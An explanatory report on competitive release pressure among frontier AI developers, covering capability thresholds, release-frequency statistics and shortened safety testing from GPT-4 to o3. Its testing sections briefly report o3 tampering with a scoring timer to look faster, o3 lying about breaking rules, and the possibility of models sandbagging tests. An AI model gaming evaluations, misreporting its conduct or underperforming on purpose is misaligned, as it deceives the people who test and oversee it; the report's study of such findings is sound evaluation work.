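# Racing Dynamics in Frontier AI Model Releases

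## Releases, capability thresholds and what counts as a race

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when its developer releases it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the few developers of such models. They release new versions in quick succession, sometimes within days of one another. People who worry about this pattern call it a race and fear that a company with a rival close behind will release a model sooner than it otherwise would, with less testing or weaker protection against misuse.

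Concern about racing has grown as models have come closer to levels of ability that their developers call dangerous. Since 2023 the main developers have published safety frameworks, in which they name those levels and say what they will do when a model reaches one. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it had placed at the more dangerous of its two levels for cyberattacks. How much competition shaped the release of such models is harder to establish than the release dates suggest.

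### From training run to release

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns from very large amounts of text and other data. In post-training, the developer makes it useful, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for doing well. Companies typically plan safety tests during training, before release and after it, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a group that evaluates AI models.

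The first users of a new model are usually the developer's own staff. This internal deployment carries its own risks because the model may have access to sensitive systems before outsiders have examined it. In August 2026, after a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also extended its monitoring of models in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's review before internal deployment.

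Capability tests measure particular abilities. When Anthropic tested its earlier model Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risk, for example, it ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, checked whether it could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and used a public set of laboratory questions. Some developers also bring in outside testers, as Google did for the model covered in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

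The results affect which safeguards the model needs. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safeguards against weapons misuse include classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final judgment on the company's risk assessment and on the release plans that depend on it. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance. Both bodies must approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway.

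The developer publishes a system card with the model, which describes its safety tests. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones.

Access to a model may come in steps. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28, 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*) and opened it to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers thirteen days later (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). A single model can therefore have two release dates, and anyone counting releases has to pick one.

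### What a capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said in advance that it will add safeguards or hold a model back. To set one, the developer starts with a threat model, a plausible path from an AI system to severe harm, and works out which abilities the system would need for it. METR found that the three most common threat models across the industry were cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and the automation of AI research.

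The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies belong, describes a two-step assessment in its report series *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. The developer first checks whether a model has a capability that could enable extreme harm if the model were released without extra safeguards. If so, the developer judges whether safeguards make the model safe enough to release or train further.

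That second judgment needs a baseline. A developer can measure risk against a fixed date in the past, but this could hold it back if others proceed with weaker safeguards. Or it can count only the risk that its own model adds to what already exists. The Forum warns that this may lead to "risk creep", since every new model on the market raises the next developer's baseline. The biology thresholds mostly avoid this problem. OpenAI compares a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic, for its more dangerous biology threshold, suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release does not change either threshold, though it may change what a company is willing to do after crossing one.

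OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model at High significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing routes, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at Critical opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent, and it needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, but OpenAI was still judging Astra by these levels in September 2026.

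Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was based on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were sets of required safeguards. The company promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The version in force since July 8, 2026 uses the term only for existing safeguards, such as ASL-3, which Anthropic first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. For future capabilities, the company now describes the safety argument a developer should be able to make, and it no longer promises to meet that standard regardless of what others do.

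Google DeepMind uses critical capability levels, which it defines as the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a given path without safeguards. It checks for them with early-warning evaluations, which it calls the core of its risk assessment (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current version of its policy, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), adds tracked capability levels in some areas. These prompt an assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, as the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains.

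| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | High, Critical | Capability or usage thresholds; "ASL" now refers only to existing safeguards | Critical capability levels; tracked levels below some of them |
| Biology | High: helps a novice make a known threat. Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or carries out the full production cycle without human intervention | Non-novel weapons: significantly helps people with basic technical training. Novel weapons: substitutes for scarce world-leading specialists | Critical and tracked levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats |
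| Cyber | High: significantly increases existing risks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems unaided, or plans and runs new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal | No threshold | Critical level for cyber misuse |
| AI research | High and Critical for "AI self-improvement" | Could replace the company's whole research staff, or AI progress doubles in pace | Critical level for machine-learning research |

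The companies' thresholds do not line up well. Anthropic has no named threshold equivalent to OpenAI's Critical level for cyber, so a count of "thresholds crossed" across companies would mean very little.

In the last row, Anthropic counts its AI-research threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation and in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling means two years of progress in one, and the gains multiply. If developers triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled pace means an 81-fold gain in one year, rather than the 18-fold gain that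 doubling 9 would suggest.

### Why a test gives a range

Testers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they measure these abilities indirectly, using substitutes such as exam questions and harmless laboratory tasks. A good score on those may overstate how much a model would help a real attacker.

Tests can also underestimate a model if elicitation is weak, meaning that testers fail to draw out everything it can do. A model may do better if it reasons step by step before answering, or if testers take the best of many attempts. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, available on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked these basic techniques, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Newer models may also recognise a test and underperform on purpose. Google examined both possibilities in its biology tests of Gemini 4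 Argon.

Testers estimate a model's capabilities as a range. The lower end is what they have seen the model do, adjusted for how well the test represents the real task. The upper end is what the model might do with better prompting, better tools or a more patient user, which testers have to estimate by argument. Anthropic's first policy tried to account for this uncertainty with a sixfold safety margin in the scale of training, but by October 2024 the company had concluded that it could not make confident predictions about such a margin with its techniques.

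The time available for testing also affects the result. Under the same early policy, Anthropic had to repeat its tests every three months. It finished one round three days late, reported that the extra days had improved the quality, and lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed elicitation. This is modest evidence, since the company was explaining a missed deadline, but it suggests how a race could do unintended damage. Testers with less time draw out less of a model's ability, and the resulting low scores make the model seem less capable than it is.

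### Reached, not ruled out, or treated as reached

A model has reached a capability threshold when the whole estimated range of its ability lies above that threshold. The developer can rule the threshold out only if the whole range lies below it. If the threshold falls inside the range, the accurate description is "not ruled out". A developer that says it is treating a threshold as reached is reporting a decision about safeguards, and whether the model has the ability remains an open question.

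Astra went through all of these in 25 days. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Before reaching a conclusion, it paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules, and by August 18 it required its strictest controls for all work involving Astra. On September 1, with more evidence, it concluded that Astra met the threshold.

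A precaution of this kind is meant to prevent harm, but it can also suit a company that wants to release quickly. If the safeguards are ready, the company can release the model while people still disagree about its abilities. Outsiders can then learn from the label what protections the model has, but little about what it can do.

In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its capability threshold for AI research, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026), the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, put that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", while a securities filing the next day put the company over it, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that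 both can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

METR, which had access to non-public data, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The crossing could therefore be dated to July or November, depending on who is judging and whether an expected crossing counts.

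### What counts as a release race

A release race occurs when developers bring releases forward, or cut preparation for them, because of what rivals have released or seem about to release. Causation is hard to establish, since nobody can observe when a company would have released its model, or which tests it would have run, if the rival had not been there.

Companies that buy similar chips and read the same research will sometimes finish models at similar times even if they aren't racing. The Mythos 5.2 system card is dated one day before Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to the public, but Google had announced its model almost two weeks earlier. We can't tell from the dates alone whether either company was responding to the other or the timing was a coincidence.

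Cheaper variants also inflate the count. A company can derive smaller and faster versions from a large model, each with its own name and launch date, even if none is more capable than the original. Anthropic's policy likewise requires a separate risk analysis for a new public model between Risk Reports only if the model is significantly more capable than those whose risks the company has already analysed. A series of small releases may reflect competition for customers, but it is weak evidence that anyone is hurrying towards a dangerous threshold.

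Faster research is the hardest of the three to separate from racing. If AI tools speed up the work, the release interval (the number of days between successive releases) will shrink even for a company with no competitors. Anthropic faces a similar problem with its AI-research threshold, which requires it to distinguish the effect of automation from that of more staff and computing power. The company has acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Competition may also be why a company invests in faster research. That would be a race too, but it would be a release race only if the company also moved a launch or cut its preparation.

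Better evidence comes from inside the companies. An internal memo that gives a rival's launch as the reason for a new date would be direct evidence of motive, but memos tend to become public through leaks and lawsuits, so the available ones are not a representative sample. Moving a launch to an earlier date soon after a competitor's announcement can also suggest racing, provided someone recorded the original date and no simpler reason, such as early completion, explains the change.

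Shortened testing matters most for safety. If research alone were speeding up, training might take less time while the testing period stayed about the same. A race would be more likely to shorten testing, with the company dropping planned tests or finishing them only after launch. But automation can also make testing quicker, and a model that barely differs from its predecessor may need less of it. It is therefore more useful to compare the tests a company planned for a model with the tests it had completed by the day of release.

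Delays are evidence against a race. OpenAI reported that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" in the summer of 2026, so competition did not stop it from slowing some of its work. But after a pause in training, the company may have made up the time by cutting release preparation, and outsiders would need the original schedule to find out.

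## How often frontier models have been released

Developers release frontier models far more often than they did in 2023. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counted 67 flagship releases from seven developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot) between March 14, 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and July 16, 2026. The average time between releases across the group fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. If that trend continued, the industry would release a flagship model every day by 2029.

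Segreto thinks competition keeps the pace up and argues that a company that slowed down would lose business customers within a quarter. He gives no figures for this, so the argument for a race relies mostly on the release dates.

### More developers, shorter gaps

The average time between releases across an industry can shrink even if no company speeds up, which is called the composition effect. Suppose three developers each release a model every 60 days. Together they average one release every 20 days. If three more developers join at the same pace, the industry average drops to 10 days. In general, release rates add, so 1/G = 1/g₁ + 1/g₂ + …, where G is the industry's average interval and each g is one developer's.

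Segreto calls the industry figure "largely a composition effect" and reports that adding four more developers to the count shortens the gaps further. He also gives separate averages for the two leading companies, which the last row below combines using the formula.

| Average gap in days | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-July |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven developers | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| Anthropic | 116 | 55 | 29 |
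| OpenAI | 103 | 52 | 35 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI together | 55 | 27 | 16 |

The combined gap for Anthropic and OpenAI is about twice the industry gap in all three periods, so the two companies made roughly half of the releases throughout. If newcomers had caused most of the fall in the industry gap, that share should have shrunk. The composition effect therefore explains why the industry gap is 8 days when the leading companies each take about a month, but it explains much less of the change since 2024. It may still matter among the other five developers. Google's gap widened in 2026, so the extra releases from that group must have come from the other four.

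Segreto's data contain some errors. He puts 29 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but the research group Epoch AI dates GPT-3 to May 28, 2020, which makes the gap more than 33 months. He also writes that Meta had released no frontier language model since April 2025, but Epoch lists Meta's Muse Spark in April 2026 and Muse Spark 1.1 in July. Adding those two would raise his count for 2026 from 23 to 25 and shorten the average gap by less than a day. These errors don't undermine the overall trend, and his choice of which models to count matters more.

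### What to count as a release

In August 2026 the investor Tunguz (2026) wrote that the major developers were releasing two new models every three days, or about 20 a month. Segreto's average of one every 8 days is about four a month. The two counts cover much of the same period but differ by a factor of five, mainly because Segreto counted only flagships, left out image, video and embedding models, and counted same-day releases from one model family as a single release.

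A company's release pace also depends on which models count as flagships. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Google had released four of its Flash models, which are fast and fairly cheap, in 106 days. The gaps between them were 63, 23 and 20 days, so Google was speeding up sharply if Flash models are counted. Over the same months, Google was late with its larger model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, which its chief executive had promised for June, so counting only Pro models would show it falling behind its own schedule.

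On November 18, three weeks after Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) described the next version, Gemini 4 Neon, as a further acceleration in Google's releases.

OpenAI's numbered versions make a useful worked example because the company has released so many of them.

| Version | Release date | Days since the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | |
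| GPT-5.1 | November 12, 2025 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 29 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 5, 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 | July 9, 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6.1 | September 29, 2026 | 26 |
| GPT-6.2 | November 17, 2026 | 49 |

The six gaps from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 average 56 days and do not fall steadily. The next three gaps average 44 days but range from 26 to 56, so they are too few and too varied to establish a speed-up.

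This seems to conflict with Segreto's finding that OpenAI's average gap between releases fell to 35 days in 2026. The four numbered versions OpenAI released in his 2026 period came 52 or 53 days apart on average, about the same as his figure for 2025. To get 35, he must have counted five or six releases. OpenAI did release other models in those months, including smaller versions of GPT-5.4 on March 17 and GPT-5.5 Instant on May 5. Whether OpenAI sped up in the first half of 2026 depends on whether one or two borderline models are counted.

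Other definitions give still more varied answers. If only a new whole number counts, OpenAI took 1,020 days to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, 877 days to reach GPT-5 and 392 days to reach GPT-6. These shrinking intervals suggest acceleration, though OpenAI decides which models get a new whole number. If every variant with its own release date counts, OpenAI had at least 17 release dates in less than 16 months, about 30 days apart on average. These variants include GPT-6 Sol, which followed Astra by 19 days, and a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for ordinary chat, which OpenAI was rolling out by November 24 (Levytam, 2026, *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*).

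### How long a model stays ahead

A stricter count includes only the models that were better than everything before them. Epoch AI counts this way using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. Epoch publishes the score and release date of every model, so outsiders can check its work.

By this measure GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on February 29, 2024. Epoch counted 17 leading models between then and June 2026, and they held first place for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, for 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests that GPT-4 may have been an outlier that rivals needed a long time to match, or that competition may have become much fiercer since.

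A model can lose first place to its own successor, so the scores can be read a third way, by developer. In the version of the data that Epoch AI used in September 2026, OpenAI replaced one of its own models in eight of the 17 changes. It held first place from September 2024 to March 2025, from April to November 2025, and from December 2025 to June 2026, for 180 to 216 days each time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro led in between, for 16 and 23 days. GPT-4's year in first place was still the longest lead, but it was less than twice as long as OpenAI's later ones, whereas comparing individual models makes it look seven times as long.

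Many of these changes in the lead also come from small differences in score. Epoch counts any increase as a new lead and warns that some fall within the margin of error. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by 0.3 points, although the 90% range for GPT-4's score alone was more than nine points wide. In the data behind Epoch's July analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which came out in June. By September, Fable 5 was ahead because Epoch had recalculated the scores, although neither model had changed.

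The leading models often have similar scores. In March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another on the Arena leaderboard (Stanford HAI, 2026). Arena computes Elo ratings from people's votes between two models' answers. A 22-point lead means people would prefer the highest-scoring of the four models to the lowest about 53% of the time. When scores are this close, a slightly better model can take first place.

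By Epoch's dates, releases set new records an average of 58 days apart in 2024 (counting from the first change of lead in February), 51 days apart in 2025 and 45 days apart in the first half of 2026. This interval fell by less than a quarter, while Segreto's industry interval fell by almost three quarters.

| | Segreto's flagship releases | New records on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12 | 6 |
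| 2025 | 24 | 7 |
| 2026, to mid-July | 23 | 4 |

The two lists don't match model for model, but they show clearly enough that most of the additional releases came from companies catching up with the best model available or filling in their range below it. These releases can still be a form of competition and give more people access to dangerous abilities, but they are weaker evidence that the most capable models are arriving much faster.

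The index can only score models that people can test, so it has no score for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), shared with partners ahead of any public release. A record of public models can therefore miss an advance that a company has already made internally.

### Faster progress or smaller steps

More releases would be more worrying if each one were as large an advance as the last. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: Epoch's own index, the length of task that AI models can complete half the time, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML, a test of machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight possible curves to the earlier results and checked how well each curve predicted the later ones.

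Three of the four measures had accelerated. Two straight lines described their progress best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models was roughly two to three times as steep. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. Epoch cautions that the three accelerating measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and training works especially well. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

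Epoch had to make sure that more frequent releases weren't creating the acceleration by themselves. Suppose a company's best model improves steadily by 12 points a year. If the company releases once a year, its newest public model is on average six months old and 6 points behind its best model. With monthly releases, the average lag is half a month, or 0.5 points. A company that switched from yearly to monthly releases would appear to gain an extra 5.5 points, even if its research hadn't sped up.

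To avoid this, one version of the analysis used a straight line between each record-setting model and the next, instead of holding the score flat until the new model arrived. The other versions used only the record-setting models, only the main numbered releases, or the best score available on each day. The conclusions held in all four, which is good evidence that the acceleration isn't just an effect of the release schedule.

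In its September update, Epoch AI estimated the pace of improvement at 14 index points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier non-reasoning models. Epoch AI describes 8 points as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

At a given yearly rate, more frequent releases mean smaller steps. The average step is the yearly rate multiplied by the interval as a fraction of a year:

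- one release a year: 14 points
- one every 56 days: 14 × 56/365, or about 2.1 points
- one every 8 days: about 0.3 points
- one a day: about 0.04 points.

Epoch's 90% range for a recent model is often 4 or 5 points wide, so nobody could tell most of the smaller steps from noise. This is a good reason to doubt that daily flagship releases would mean much. Segreto himself regards release frequency as "marketing noise" if the gain per release shrinks. He also thinks that part of the recent speed-up came from a one-time switch to smaller, more frequent updates.

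Competition may have contributed to the 14-point rate, since rivals give companies a reason to spend more on research. Developers are making progress faster, but they also divide it among more releases, so assuming each release is as large an advance as older ones were would overstate the growth in capability.

The change in score from one release to the next varies a lot around the average. On Epoch's scores, OpenAI's six steps from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 were −0.4, +3.7, +2.9, +0.3, +2.2 and +2.4 points. The drop at GPT-5.1 is too small to be meaningful, but it followed the longest gap, 97 days. The largest gain came 29 days later, with GPT-5.2. Anyone judging by the length of the gap would have wrongly expected GPT-5.1 to bring a larger gain than GPT-5.2, and so to need more new testing.

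A new model may also improve mainly in cost or speed. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. These points are on a different scale from Epoch's. Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Neon was only slightly more intelligent than Carbon but cost about 17% less per task.

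### Testing time and motive

The time between releases is also a poor guide to how long a company tested a model. Developers can work on several models at once, so they can release models more often without testing each one for less time. For example, a company that spends six months preparing each model but starts a new one every month will eventually release one a month. A company could also keep releasing a model every two months while steadily reducing the time it gives to safety tests.

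Release dates don't show whether a developer delayed a model or limited access to it. GPT-6 Astra came out 56 days after GPT-5.6, which is exactly the average gap for the earlier versions. But Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing, after finding that the model's cyber abilities could reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI also limited access on September 3 to a small set of organisations.

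GPT-5.2's release date looks like a response to a rival. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead on Epoch's index on November 18, 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then declared a "code red" inside the company and promised a new model that would outperform Google's. GPT-5.2 came out 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro and 29 days after GPT-5.1. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, acknowledged that the extra resources had helped with the release but denied that they were "the reason it's coming out this week in particular", according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI launches new ChatGPT model focused on providing ‘professional’ assistance*.

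Simo had an interest in denying this, and the denial covers only the choice of week. It doesn't rule out that OpenAI would otherwise have released GPT-5.2 a month or two later.

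## Safety testing time from GPT-4 to o3, 2022 to 2025

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, spent about six months testing it and making it safer, and released it on March 14, 2023. Critics have since compared later releases with that six-month period. They say OpenAI's testing shrank to a week for GPT-4o in May 2024 and to days for the reasoning model o3 in April 2025.

The six months given for GPT-4 covers more than testing. Outside experts tried to get harmful answers from the model, OpenAI trained it to refuse, and the experts tried again. OpenAI had not yet written a safety framework, so nobody was testing GPT-4 against capability thresholds. The later figures mostly cover a final round of tests, so the drop from six months to a week overstates how much testing time fell.

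### Bing Chat and Bard

Some members of the public were using GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. On February 7, 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced Bing Chat, a chatbot for its search engine, and opened it to a limited number of users. Microsoft confirmed in March that the chatbot had been running on an early version of GPT-4. Users found that it sometimes produced threats or declarations of love in long conversations, and on February 17 Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions. The last five weeks of GPT-4's preparation therefore overlapped with public use.

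Google had announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, one day before Microsoft's event. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that his company had made Google dance. But Google allowed only selected testers to use Bard until March 21. The rivalry may have hurried Bard's announcement more than its release, and these dates are no evidence that it shortened OpenAI's work on GPT-4.

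### One week for GPT-4o

In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. GPT-4o, released on May 13, 2024, gave the company its first big chance to apply its new safety framework. Two months later the Washington Post, citing three anonymous sources, reported that some members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One source complained that the company had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

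A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, confirmed to the Post that the tests had taken one week. He thought this was enough but admitted that the schedule had been "squeezed". In April he and the company's leaders had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team also held practice runs and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready when the model arrived, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that there would be little time to analyse them.

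The week of testing followed several weeks of preparation, and OpenAI had a plan for responding to a bad result without cancelling the launch. But the plan could only work if the testers noticed the problem within that week, and the advisers had little time to catch what the testers missed.

GPT-4o was also a fairly small advance. METR later estimated its time horizon at about 9 minutes, compared with 5 minutes for GPT-4. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass its safety tests. Even so, the preparedness team's representative recalled their conclusion afterwards as "Let's not do it again". An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had committed to allocating more time in future.

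### The Financial Times report and o3

Nine months later, on April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to test its newest models. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester from the report: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

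The sources also objected to what OpenAI was testing. Testers can estimate how far someone could misuse a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on specialised material, such as texts on dangerous biology. This takes custom data and outside experts. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had done such tests only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model released earlier in 2025, gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models.

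A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, versions of a model saved during development, instead of the models it released. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no agreed standard required fine-tuning tests.

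OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini five days after the report. In the system card, OpenAI described tests by METR, Apollo Research (which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models), the security company Pattern Labs, and government institutes in the United States and Britain. It gave outside assessors early checkpoints and the final candidates for launch. METR's results came from the early checkpoints.

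METR was not satisfied with the time it had. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's description of an evaluation "conducted in a relatively short time" with only "simple agent scaffolds". A scaffold is software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.

OpenAI said METR's work took 15 days, while The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest* gives three weeks. Fifteen working days are three weeks, which may explain the difference. Both figures are longer than the few days that the Financial Times described. METR could start earlier than anyone who waited for the final model because it was testing an unfinished one.

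METR's access to other OpenAI models that year also suggests that testing time did not decline steadily. METR received a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before release and had access to GPT-5 four weeks before release.

| Model | Release date | METR's access before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 27, 2025 | One week, earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 16, 2025 | About three weeks, earlier checkpoints |
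| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | Four weeks |

### Late and missing documents

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card (Google's term for a system card), and published one about three weeks later. Google said this was because the release was experimental, and that it had already done safety tests. People could use the model during those three weeks but had no way to check what Google had tested.

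OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on April 14 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. That is defensible if system cards are mainly meant to report new dangerous capabilities, which a model weaker than its predecessors is unlikely to have. But a weaker model can still have new flaws. The security company SplxAI tested GPT-4.1 and warned that customers who reused instructions written for an older model could introduce new vulnerabilities. SplxAI researcher Jurinčić told CyberScoop that his team needed four to five hours to write instructions that worked well.

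OpenAI published the o3 system card on time but added a section on the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) on April 24, eight days after the launch. The late addition doesn't prove that the tests were late. OpenAI may have postponed planned work until after the release, or it may have added research that it had never intended to finish before then.

### Whether testing got shorter, and whether it got worse

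There is good evidence that OpenAI shortened its testing. An OpenAI representative confirmed the one-week testing period for GPT-4o. Eight people gave the Financial Times broadly the same account of o3's testing, and OpenAI responded by defending its efficiency. The size of the drop is much less certain, because "six months" includes safety training and "days" may refer only to the last tests on a nearly finished model. METR also had longer access to o3, so the shortest periods did not apply to every tester.

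Whether the testing got worse depends on the measure. OpenAI tested o3 for a wider range of dangers than anyone had tested GPT-4 for, and the outside groups found problems in the time they had. METR caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of its attempts at tasks. In one task, which was to make a piece of code run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by changing the timer so that the code appeared to run almost instantly. Apollo found that o3 sometimes lied about breaking rules it had been given.

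But the tests were shallower than o3 required. METR estimated o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half, ten times its later estimate for GPT-4o. A model that can do longer tasks takes longer to test, because each attempt lasts longer and testers have more ways to improve its performance. METR had the same problem in September 2024 with o1-preview, an earlier reasoning model. Over about ten days, small improvements to METR's scaffold produced large gains, and METR concluded that it "could not confidently upper-bound" the model's capabilities. The lack of fine-tuning tests on newer models makes their capabilities even harder to bound.

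The cyber tests of o3 show how little a low score can establish. Pattern Labs gave the model 36 challenges, and o3 solved 16 of the 19 easy ones, 7 of the 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The company concluded that o3 would be of only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. But a model that could solve half of all such hard challenges would still fail all four randomly chosen ones with a probability of (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. The result is reasonable evidence that o3 was not excellent at such attacks, but it doesn't show how far below excellent it was. More hard challenges would give a more precise estimate, but they take time to build and run.

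### Whether competition was the cause

The evidence about motive is weaker. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times' sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. These sources were close enough to the work for this to be more than an outsider's guess. But the published accounts cite no instruction to shorten a test because of a rival's launch, and they don't give OpenAI's original test schedule. For GPT-4o, the Post's sources blamed a launch date set by the company's leaders. That date was one day before Google's annual developer conference and may have been chosen for that reason.

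The general pattern is also consistent with competitive pressure. OpenAI spent the longest testing GPT-4, when it had no close rival, and was preparing o3 around the time that Gemini 2.5 Pro briefly led Epoch AI's index. The week it released o3, OpenAI also revised its safety framework so that it could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Yet OpenAI had other reasons to shorten testing. It had just raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, and its investors would have wanted new products even without rivals. By 2025 it also had a routine for testing models, which it lacked in 2022. Competition probably contributed to the shorter schedule, but these sources don't show how many days it removed.

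### Faster tests and experience with earlier models

OpenAI's claim that it could do the same work in less time is partly right. Many results in the o3 system card come from automatic graders, which check large numbers of answers for dangerous advice or invented facts. Once a company has built an automatic test, it can rerun it on each new model with little extra work.

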